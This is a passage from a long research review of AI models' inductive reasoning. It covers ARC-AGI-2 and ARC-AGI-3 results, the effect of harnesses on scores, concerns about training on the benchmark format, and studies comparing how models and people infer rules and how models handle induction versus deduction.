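Chollet guessed that o3 searched among possible chains of thought, each acting like a program in ordinary language. This would make o3 an example of the search he had called for, but OpenAI hadn't published how it worked. A reasoning model like o3 is still a neural network trained by gradient descent, so o3 is strong evidence against the claim that no such network could assemble a new procedure from a few examples. GPT-4o's low score is consistent with the narrower claim that a network can't do this in a single quick response.

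### A harder set, and signs of targeted training

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second set of puzzles in the same format, with more rules that interact or depend on context. The best score in May 2025 was 3.0%. That year's contest drew 1,455 teams, and the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), gives the top result as 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. People without any training could solve all the puzzles, though no single person necessarily solved every one.

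By July 2026, general-purpose models had passed 90%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 90.4%. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%. On the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, ten entries are tied at 98.5%, so it can no longer separate the best models.

ARC Prize attributes much of this progress to "refinement loops", in which a system proposes an answer or a program, checks it against the examples, and revises it. This can happen inside a reasoning model's chain of thought or in software around the model. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a refinement loop with no neural network that uses evolutionary search to find programs that compress the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. When they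 combined it with the neural network that had won in 2025, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, so the two systems were again solving different puzzles.

However, developers knew the puzzle format and could train models on large numbers of similar puzzles. OpenAI had included about three-quarters of ARC's public training puzzles in the o3 preview's training data. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a prompt that gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still used the colour that ARC assigns to each digit, which it must have learned from ARC material in its training data.

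This doesn't mean the model had seen the answers, since ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles off the internet. But a learner that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles starts with a much better prior over rules than Chollet intended. By his formula, the same score indicates less intelligence. We can't say how much less, because companies don't publish what they train on.

### Games without instructions

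ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the examples with games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at each step a model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The model is not told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to find the rules and the goal by acting. Later levels of each game build on earlier ones. Chollet (2026) says the games rely only on core knowledge and that people can solve all of them.

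Scores on the games aren't comparable with those on the earlier puzzles. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the calculation. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best sets the standard. The score for a completed level is

(human actions / model's actions)²,

with a maximum of 100%. A model that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25%. ARC Prize planned to stop a model after five times the human number of actions, and under that limit every completed level earns at least 4%. A total below 1% therefore means that the model completed less than a quarter of the levels (counting later levels for more, as the scoring does).

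All the leading models scored below 1% at first. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% in The Decoder's launch report, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% in ARC Prize's revised figures. To find out why the models did so badly, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by two slightly later ones, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* gives examples. In a game called cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotates a container, and by its sixth that another pours paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container and dip it to copy a picture in the corner of the screen. In another game, GPT-5.5 guessed that it might be playing the arcade game Breakout and wasted its actions on that theory.

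Both are failures of induction, but of different kinds. In cd82 the model learned what single actions did but didn't combine them into a rule for the whole game. In the second case it chose a familiar rule because of a superficial resemblance. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* points out that players must also carry what they learn in one level over to the next, so a model can infer a rule correctly and still fail by losing track of it.

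Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.16% in July. It solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human standard, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It turned some games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers hadn't seen a model do. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, which wasn't true of earlier models. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor and roughly tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games. The results suggest that part of the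 jump came from such training, though a few games are weak evidence and his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

### How much should a model be allowed to remember?

When Opus 5 set its record, OpenAI was objecting to ARC Prize's official harness, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that uses two general features of OpenAI's software. One retains the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long session so that the session still fits in the model's input. No leading model had got past the first level of cd82, the painting game, with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's setup.

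The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with these settings, compared with 30.2% for Opus 5. This comparison is misleading because OpenAI used the public games, while the official scores come from a separate set that isn't public. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33% on the public games without the settings, so the settings nearly tripled its score.

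Chollet accepted the main point. He said a harness must not contain knowledge about the test, but can use general settings available to every customer if the tester reports them along with the cost. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction to shorten long sessions.

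The difference was large for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives its scores and the cost of each run at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
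| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. When both use the "high" setting, the gap is 45 points. Less reasoning also made a run more expensive, because Astra needed more actions to finish a game. With the adapter, the effort level hardly affected the score, probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to spend effort repeating inferences it had already made.

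The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. The adapter result seems more relevant to whether a model can infer the rules of an unfamiliar game, because people who play these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and nothing in the adapter describes the games.

A harness written for particular games may not help with others. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its hand-made harness had been built for, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, is less specialized. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves by running the program. With Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it reached about 99% on the public games. ARC Prize hasn't verified this, and the team reran low-scoring games on a stronger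 model and kept the better result. But GPT-5.6 Sol's jump from 13.33% to 95.35% is too large to dismiss for that reason. It suggests that the model could already write correct rules for most of the games, but didn't routinely write them down and test them without the harness.

### The rules Astra wrote

Astra seems to have acquired that habit. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules, and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. In Chollet's terms, this looks like abstraction over programs. In 2020 people had to supply the operations and the search, and in Schema they supplied the instruction to write and test a program. Astra did both without being told to. The written rules don't prove that its choices depended on them, but finishing nearly every level in few moves would be hard with the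 wrong rules.

ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, notes that this comparison comes from the adapter run, in which Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves per level. Only moves that change the game count as actions. Astra could consider any number of possibilities between moves, while a person curious about a button will usually just press it. The comparison therefore shows that Astra learned more from each observation, but not that it needed less time, computing or earlier training than a person.

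The best run was also expensive, at nearly $19,000. But Chollet's 2019 formula leaves out computing, so by his definition the expense doesn't count against Astra's intelligence. The enormous amount of text and practice problems a model is trained on does count against it, because that is prior knowledge and experience.

OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test and effectively reached human parity on it. ARC Prize replied that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Knoop as saying that evidence of AGI is lacking. Chollet took a similar view, according to a Beam AI report at the time. He saw something new in how Astra modelled unfamiliar games and in its shorthand, but pointed out that so far there were only benchmark scores. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire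 *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, which no single set of games could establish.

### Since September

Other companies have caught up. In ARC Prize's table, Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% in October, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 100%. The table doesn't list the harness used for each score, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter run, so the other scores near 100% probably also come from setups that retain reasoning.

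Models outside this leading group mostly do not do well on ARC-AGI-3, even when they are good at the older puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the harness, but being able to infer a rule from examples that someone else has chosen is not enough to play these games well.

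The 2026 contest will test entries on different terms, because they must run within strict computing limits and winners must share their methods. Submissions closed on 2 November, and results are due on 4 December. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent that scores 100%. When ARC Prize awarded the first interim prize, it explained that the contest uses hidden games, so entrants can't memorise them.

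Another objection, which Buntz raises, is that the games are bounded and deterministic. One careful trial can therefore settle what an action does in a given situation, and a single failed prediction refutes a rule. A doctor may give the same drug to two similar patients and see only one recover, which isn't enough to reject a theory. The games also have a goal that somebody designed and a player can reach. Case and Danger describe a planned ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, which would presumably remove at least the fixed goal.

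## Whether models find the intended rule

An ARC score counts correct grids or completed levels, so it doesn't show which rule the solver used. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, what someone does on a test, from *competence*, the general ability the test is supposed to measure. A student who has memorised old exam papers may score well without understanding the subject, and another who understands it may lose marks for bad handwriting.

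Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues looked for gaps of both kinds in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. In one of their *ConceptARC* puzzles, the highest and lowest shapes in each grid disappear. A person described the rule as removing the top object and the bottom object. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the grids as digits, came up with a different procedure:

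1. Sort the shapes by size, smallest first.
2. If two shapes are the same size, put the one with the lower colour number first.
3. Remove the first two shapes on the list.

This fits every example, but only by coincidence, because the digits are arbitrary labels for the colours. On the new grid it gave the wrong answer.

In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. Suppose a row contains the colours 3, 5 and 8. The middle colour is 5, and so is the second smallest number. If we swap the first two cells, the middle colour becomes 3, but Claude's rule still gives 5. On the test grid, the two rules gave the same answer, so Claude got full marks.

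### How often the rule was not the intended one

The researchers tested three reasoning models from 2025 on 480 test grids covering 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". They sorted the rules the models stated into three classes: intended rules, unintended rules that fit the examples, and incorrect rules that don't fit them. They compared these with rules people had written in an earlier study of the same puzzles.

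With text input, OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles on its first attempt. People solved 73%, working from images. The researchers then examined the rules from a setting in which the models could also run Python code, where o3 solved 76%. The rules behind the correct answers break down as follows:

| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
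| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers rested on an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. This comparison is less certain because some of the human rules were unclear or missing, as the last column shows. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, people's share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. More plausibly, they resembled the other human rules, and leaving them out gives about 9%.

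The earlier study also didn't collect rules from people who drew the wrong grid, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts as the models. Classifying the rules took judgement, but four annotators who independently classified a sample agreed 85% of the time on average. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell in the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases, although the overall proportion of rules in each class was stable. The models' stated rules seem to describe what they did, since the rules matched their grids in over 90% of cases.

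Some of the unintended rules were close to the intended concept. Gemini's rule for finding cells outside a shape selected cells next to an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. This is nearly what "outside" means, but the rule would remove only the rim of a thick object. Claude's rule for finding the bottom shape in a pile selected the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. A partly covered shape shows fewer cells, but a thin cross on top of the pile also fills little of its bounding box.

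A preliminary test suggests that GPT-5.2, a somewhat newer model, also depended on the digits. The researchers replaced each digit in the original ARC puzzles with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "@" for 3. The model's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They attribute the drop to training on ARC puzzles in the usual format, but the symbols may also be harder for a model to read as a grid.

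### Rules the models could state but not draw

When the models received the puzzles as images instead of text, their scores fell sharply. Without Python, none solved more than 7%. With Python, o3 could use image-analysis software and reached 29%, but Claude and Gemini stayed below 7%.

Even so, all three stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid. With Python, o3 stated it on 40% of the puzzles, Gemini on 24% and Claude on 14%. Many of the wrong grids came from misreading the picture, such as getting the grid size wrong or placing an object slightly off. In this setting, the scores underestimated the models' grasp of the rules.

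Models may also have had trouble drawing the answer grid when puzzles were given as text. On counting puzzles, where the answer is often a short row of cells, o3 scored 80% and people 61%. On puzzles that require removing stray cells and reproducing everything else, o3 scored 47% and people 89%. But the models also used unintended rules unusually often on the cell-removal puzzles, so the difficulty of producing a large grid probably doesn't fully explain the low score.

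### Ten test grids for each rule

A single test grid is a weak check, because two different rules may give the same answer for it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates many examples of the same rule. It combines a layout, such as a hollow rectangle surrounded by dots, with a way of selecting objects and an action, such as recolouring them green. They used it to make 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each *ConceptARC* concept, and checked them by hand. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test inputs.

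The tests covered eight open-weight language models, which anyone can download, and no leading proprietary ones. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63% of the test inputs correctly. It solved at least one of the ten test inputs on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%.

If Qwen had either found the rule and applied it perfectly or missed it completely, both of those figures would have been 63%. If it had instead had an independent 63% chance of solving each input, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of the puzzles. The actual result lies between these extremes. Qwen may often have found a rule that works for only some inputs, or found the right rule but misapplied it on others. Faulty puzzles are probably not the main cause, because on 69% of the puzzles, every test input was solved by at least one model.

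Qwen did best on finding centres (83%) and extending lines to a boundary (81%). It did worst on counting (33%), telling same from different (36%) and ordering (40%). Its counting score is surprisingly low next to o3's 80%, but the two models were tested on different puzzles. The original puzzles usually show a count as a separate bar, whereas the new ones draw it as stripes over the input grid, which Mondorf and colleagues suggest may be harder. A model's score on a concept may therefore depend partly on how the puzzles present it.

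The researchers also trained a small network, with about 18 million parameters, on the worked examples alone. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test inputs for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, this rose to 58%, more than any of the language models achieved with three. The extra examples presumably ruled out many of the shortcuts that fit the first three. So the network could represent most of these rules, but three examples weren't enough for it to identify them.

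### What the models' vectors have in common

Mondorf's group also looked for abstractions inside the models. They recorded Qwen's internal vector at the end of the third worked example, when the model should have had enough information to infer the rule, and averaged it over eight sets of examples for each puzzle. They then checked whether each puzzle's vector was closer to that of a puzzle with the same action or one with a different action. If the vectors carried no information about the action, the puzzle with the same action would be closer half the time.

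In the early layers, the vectors mostly grouped puzzles by layout. By layer 39, the puzzle with the same action was closer 73% of the time. The same test gave 65% for puzzles that shared a concept and 58% for puzzles that selected objects in the same way. The figure for actions fell only to 72% among puzzles that looked alike, so visual similarity explains little of the grouping by action.

This suggests that Qwen has an abstraction for "move it" or "recolour it" that covers very different puzzles, but that it represents less clearly which objects to move or recolour. Gemini's rule for the first puzzle had a similar flaw, as it correctly removed two shapes but chose them by the wrong criterion. The connection is speculative, because Gemini is a different model. The evidence about Qwen is also only correlational, because Mondorf's group didn't alter the vectors to see whether the answers changed,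 whereas Yang's group did run that kind of test on attention heads.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers have had a similar dispute over letter-string puzzles like those of Hofstadter and Mitchell. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as people on them. Damian Hodel and Jevin West answered in *Response* (2023) with puzzles that used an invented alphabet and larger steps between letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used shuffled alphabets and alphabets made of symbols in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024).

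Suppose the alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w. If *xyl* changes to *xyk*, then *ylk* should change to *ylw*. This is the same rule that turns *abc* into *abd*. A solver who has abstracted that rule from the usual alphabet should be able to apply it to any other.

*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that the 136 people in Lewis and Mitchell's study did significantly better than GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the models got much worse when the alphabet changed. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a similar result for puzzles with a grid of digits. Moving the blank cell away from its usual corner had little effect on people's performance but made the models' worse.

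Webb and his colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that finding the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet requires counting positions, which language models do badly. GPT-4 solved the shuffled puzzles about as well as people when they let it run code to do the counting, but did much worse without code.

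This is a good reply to the claim that GPT-4 lacked the abstraction, because GPT-4 still had to work out what to count. It also confirms that GPT-4 couldn't reliably use the abstraction on its own outside the familiar alphabet. Melanie Mitchell's group later reached a conclusion about images much like Webb's, that models could state rules they couldn't carry out.

Poor execution can also affect puzzles that use the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested small open models on rules such as *bcd* → *acd*, which moves the first letter back one step. After two examples, a Gemma model always got the unchanged last letter right, but it got the changed letter right only 24% of the time. With the same number of examples, the models mostly solved the forward version, *abc* → *abd*. A person who recites the alphabet only forwards might also have trouble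 with the backward step. However, we can't tell from wrong letters alone whether a model missed the rule or couldn't take that step.

### Five uses of one rule

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than answer the next question. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether this is true of more recent models. For each ARC puzzle, a model had to

- write a program that carries out the rule,
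- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it,
- make up a new example,
- repair a faulty example,
- find an input that would produce a given output.

They used the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new puzzles of their own, called P-ARC. The table shows the share of puzzles on which each model drew the correct grid, and the share on which it succeeded at all five tasks.

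| | ARC-AGI-1, grid | ARC-AGI-1, all five | P-ARC, grid | P-ARC, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |

The drop is partly due to each model having five chances to fail. Based on its separate task scores, GPT-5.4 would have passed all five tasks on only 34% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles if its results had been independent, but it passed them all on 47%. The change in ranking is harder to explain by the number of tasks. Kimi drew the fewest correct grids on ARC-AGI-1, yet it passed all five tasks about as often as Claude and almost twice as often as MiniMax.

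Beger and colleagues also looked at puzzles where a model's program had passed all the original examples and the test. When the model got another task for the same puzzle wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. A fully correct program can hardly agree with a wrong answer, so this low figure is close to what we should expect, though they take it as evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly formalised. It is more useful to know how often such contradictions happened. In the published counts for GPT-5.4 on ARC-AGI-1, they affected about 2% of its judgements of pairs, 4% of the inputs it inferred and 12% of the examples it made up.

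These contradictions may have arisen because GPT-5.4 inferred one rule when it wrote the program and another when it made up an example, rather than because it held a rule and broke it. Each task began in a fresh session, so the models couldn't remember a rule from one task to the next, as a person normally would. GPT-5.4's results also varied a good deal between complete runs. It passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups.

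The very low scores on P-ARC come from only 50 puzzles, and we don't know how well people would do. The team kept a puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author could draw the right grid, but this check didn't cover the five other tasks, one of which requires programming. The models ran mostly at low reasoning effort. Claude's score for all five tasks on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 38% to 22% without its thinking budget, so more reasoning might have raised the scores. *PotARCin* doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or the other models that now finish nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game.

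### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

Any set of examples fits more than one rule, as Goodman showed with his emeralds, so choosing an unintended rule that fits them all is not a logical error. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence* accepts this and describes such rules as a mismatch with the designers' rules. The models' input also contained the digits, while people who saw coloured shapes had no numbers to sort them by.

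People's biases also lead them away from the intended rule. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 ARC puzzles to 40 people under supervision and 220 people online. With up to three attempts at each puzzle, the supervised group solved about 90% and the online group about 80%. People who went wrong often drew the same wrong grid. In one puzzle about completing a rotating pattern, 54 people were right on their first attempt and 71 gave one of three common wrong answers.

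Ahn and colleagues see these shared errors as signs of an inductive bias, which they consider necessary for learning from a few examples rather than a flaw. They add that some of the popular wrong answers rested on assumptions that didn't strictly fit the examples, whereas the unintended rules in the study of o3 did fit the examples given. We can't fairly call choosing an unintended rule an inductive bias in people but a failure of abstraction in machines.

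But some biases serve a task better than others. From the percentages published for o3 with text and Python, we can calculate how often it drew the new grid correctly with each kind of rule. On 275 puzzles, o3 stated the intended rule, and it drew 264 of the grids correctly (96%). On another 137, it stated an unintended rule that also fitted the examples, and it drew only 76 correctly (55%).

The intended rule has an advantage here because it defines the right answer, as it does in many ordinary requests. Someone who corrects three invoices and asks an assistant to correct the rest wants the assistant to follow the rule they had in mind, even if another rule fits the three corrections. An unintended rule gives the right answers only while the coincidence behind it lasts, and whoever sets the next puzzle can end that coincidence by changing the colours.

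## Induction and deduction compared in the same models

The argument that machines deduce well and induce badly implies that a model should do much better when its prompt contains a rule than when it contains only examples of the rule. The history given in a textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), suggests the opposite. The textbook says that mainstream machine learning has long focused on inductive tasks, such as learning to classify texts from labelled examples, and that language models need special prompting or further training to manage complex deduction. Researchers can test the prediction by giving one model the same task twice, once with the rule and once with only examples.

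### Adding in an unknown base

*Inductive or Deductive?* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared induction and deduction in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. One task was to add two-digit numbers in different bases. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches 9, so 76 + 76 = 163. In the right-hand column, 6 + 6 makes one nine and 3, which leaves 3 and carries 1. In the next column, 7 + 7 + 1 makes one nine and 6. The same sum gives 174 in base 8 and 152 in base 10, so this one example is enough to identify the base.

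In the deductive version, the prompt named the base. In the inductive version, it gave eight worked sums and said that the base was unknown. GPT-4 then either answered new sums itself or wrote a Python program for the computer to run. These are its scores:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base named, no examples | 60.0% | 69.7% | 99.9% | 55.1% | 81.9% |
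| Base named, 8 examples | 57.6% | 71.7% | 86.0% | 54.0% | 86.2% |
| 8 examples only | 25.5% | 26.8% | 54.5% | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| 8 examples only, Python does the adding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cheng and colleagues compared the first row with the last and concluded that deduction was harder than induction for GPT-4. They also gave GPT-3.5 a correct program for base 9 and asked it to work out the answers without running the program, and it got 20% right.

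So these models often made mistakes when they carried out an unfamiliar procedure themselves. But the comparison doesn't show that their induction was stronger, because Python helped with only one of the two versions. The two middle rows are a fairer test, since GPT-4 saw eight examples and did the addition itself in both. In base 9, it got 72% right when the prompt specified the base and 27% when it didn't.

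The induction was also easy, because the prompt revealed that only the base varied, which left few possible rules. Cheng and colleagues accept that the search would be overwhelming without this restriction. Even with it, Claude 3 Sonnet's programs got every sum wrong in bases 8 and 9.

Another of their tasks made deduction look worse than it was. GPT-4 had to give the coordinates of furniture in a room 500 units wide and 500 long, from directions such as "east". Without examples, it got only 12% of ordinary rooms right, and with eight examples it got all of them right. The prompt without examples left out the convention that an object to the east belongs at the middle of the east wall, at (500, 250), and GPT-4 couldn't have deduced that from the directions.

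### Arithmetic with altered rules

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models on sums from a well-known set of school mathematics problems, after changing the rules of arithmetic in one of nine ways. One change reverses the digits of every number, including the result. Under this rule, 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322, so the answer is 223. Other changes add a constant to every result, make every result negative, or swap two digits. A model that ignores the change still gets about 20% of the answers right, because the change sometimes doesn't affect the answer.

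The table shows average scores on five sets of 405 problems.

| | Rule only | 8 examples | 512 examples | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 73.3% | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 83.5% | 61.4% | 65.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 40.3% | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7% | 40.8% | 51.1% | 81.8% |

The last two columns give the best comparison, because the prompts differ only in whether they contain the rule. The 73.3% has no exact counterpart, because there is no score for the rule with eight examples. Leaving out the rule lowered the score by about 9 points for GPT-5, 21 for GPT-5-nano, and about 30 for each of the other two. GPT-5 got only 3.6% of the answers wrong when it had both the rule and the examples, so most of its errors without the rule seem to come from induction.

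GPT-5 also did slightly better with 512 examples than with the rule alone, perhaps partly because the rules were so brief. "The digits 2 and 8 were exchanged" doesn't specify whether to exchange them in the answer too. The prompts often included a note about this, but examples would make it clear.

O'Brien and colleagues also examined Qwen2.5 72B's errors. With few examples, it mostly fell back on ordinary arithmetic. With more examples, it did this less often and made more failed attempts at the new rule. A learner with a strong prior for ordinary arithmetic would behave this way, and people might have the same trouble at first.

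They then tried to teach induction by fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model on eight of the changes and testing it on the ninth. The model improved by 31 points when the ninth change made results negative, but it improved little or not at all on most of the others, and its score fell by 25.5 points on swapped digits. They concluded that the training taught the model superficial patterns instead of a general skill. But eight kinds of rule are very few, and the small regression transformers described earlier could solve new problems only after training on a large collection of functions.

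### When written reasoning hurts

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* that reasoning can make models worse at induction, even though being able to try out a rule and check it before answering ought to help. They invented hidden rules for versions of chess, Texas hold'em, a dice game and blackjack, and mixed them with ordinary rules. For example, one special chess piece moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Eight models read records of legal play and had to state the rules.

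Most models scored above 90% on the ordinary rules. On the first special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the corresponding reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, scored below 25%. The other games showed similar gaps.

To explain this, Jin and colleagues treat a model's current guess as a point at some distance from the truth. At each written step, the model poses a smaller question, answers it, and moves its guess. With the notation slightly changed,

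new error = (1 − γα) × old error + γε.

Here γ is how far the model moves its guess in response to the answer, α is how relevant the smaller question was, from −1 to 1, and ε is random error in the answer. The model can go wrong in three ways:

1. It poses a bad question. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the answers contain no random error. Relevant questions (α = 1) halve the error at each step, so an error of 10 shrinks to 0.3 in five steps. Misleading questions (α = −1) raise it by half each time, to 76.
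2. It poses a good question but answers it wrongly. Later steps then start from the mistake.
3. It stops too early or too late.

Jin and colleagues claim that the expected error first falls and then rises, so that there is a best number of steps. But the equation doesn't produce this pattern by itself. Suppose every question is relevant, γ is 0.5, the squared error starts at 100 and the random error has a variance of 12. The expected squared error then falls from 100 to 28, 10, 5.5 and 4.4, and levels off at 4. Further steps barely reduce the error, but they don't increase it. The error can start rising only if later steps differ from earlier ones, for instance because the questions become less relevant. That may well happen in practice, but it is an additional assumption.

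Two people classified the mistakes that three reasoning models made in each game. Between 79% and 95% of the failures, depending on the game and the model, were wrong answers to reasonable questions. The most common kind, at 40% to 61% of all failures, was using arithmetic where it didn't apply, such as treating the suits of playing cards as numbers. Stopping at the wrong point never accounted for more than 8%.

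The reasoning models improved considerably when Jin and colleagues gave them better instructions. The researchers provided a template that separated listing the pieces or cards, proposing rules and checking them, added worked examples without arithmetic, and limited the reasoning to 1,000 tokens. The reasoning models then did better than the ordinary ones in most of the games, so the trouble was with how they reasoned rather than with writing out steps as such.

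The original gap may also be partly due to the choice of models. The version of DeepSeek-R1 tested had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o was one of the models tested, and it also judged whether a stated rule matched the real one. Neither point fully explains why o3 did so badly, but reasoning models have done better on other tests of induction, including the ARC puzzles, where o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o.

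### Examples that identify the rule

In many tests of induction, more than one rule fits the examples. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using rules for changing strings of letters. One simple rule is "change *a* to *b* if the letter before it is *b*", which turns *ba* into *bb*.

Suppose a learner knows that the only letters are *a* and *b*, and that what happens to a letter depends on that letter and the one before it. The results for *a*, *b*, *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* then determine the whole function, and a known algorithm can recover it efficiently. The models' prompts included this background information and enough examples to identify the function.

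A harder setting used four letters, three rules, and a window of four letters that could affect the result. For one type of function, the minimum set of examples contains 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 strings, and the prompts had twice the minimum. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, found between 63% and 73% of the individual rules, depending on the type of function. But its complete answer reproduced every example for only one of the ten functions in each of two types, and for three of the ten in the third. Five other models didn't reproduce every example for any function.

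o3-mini scored 5.69% overall on the benchmark. The score is this low largely because the setting with the most possible contexts counts about 164 times as much as the one with the fewest. When Hua and colleagues replaced the weights with their logarithms, the score rose to 33.93%.

More worryingly, scores fell when the prompt contained more distinct examples. Repeating the same examples lowered scores much less, so prompt length wasn't the main cause. The smallest set already identified the function, so the extra examples shouldn't have hurt a good learner. GPT-5 didn't show this weakness on altered arithmetic, where its accuracy was higher with 512 examples than with 8, although the two tasks are quite different.

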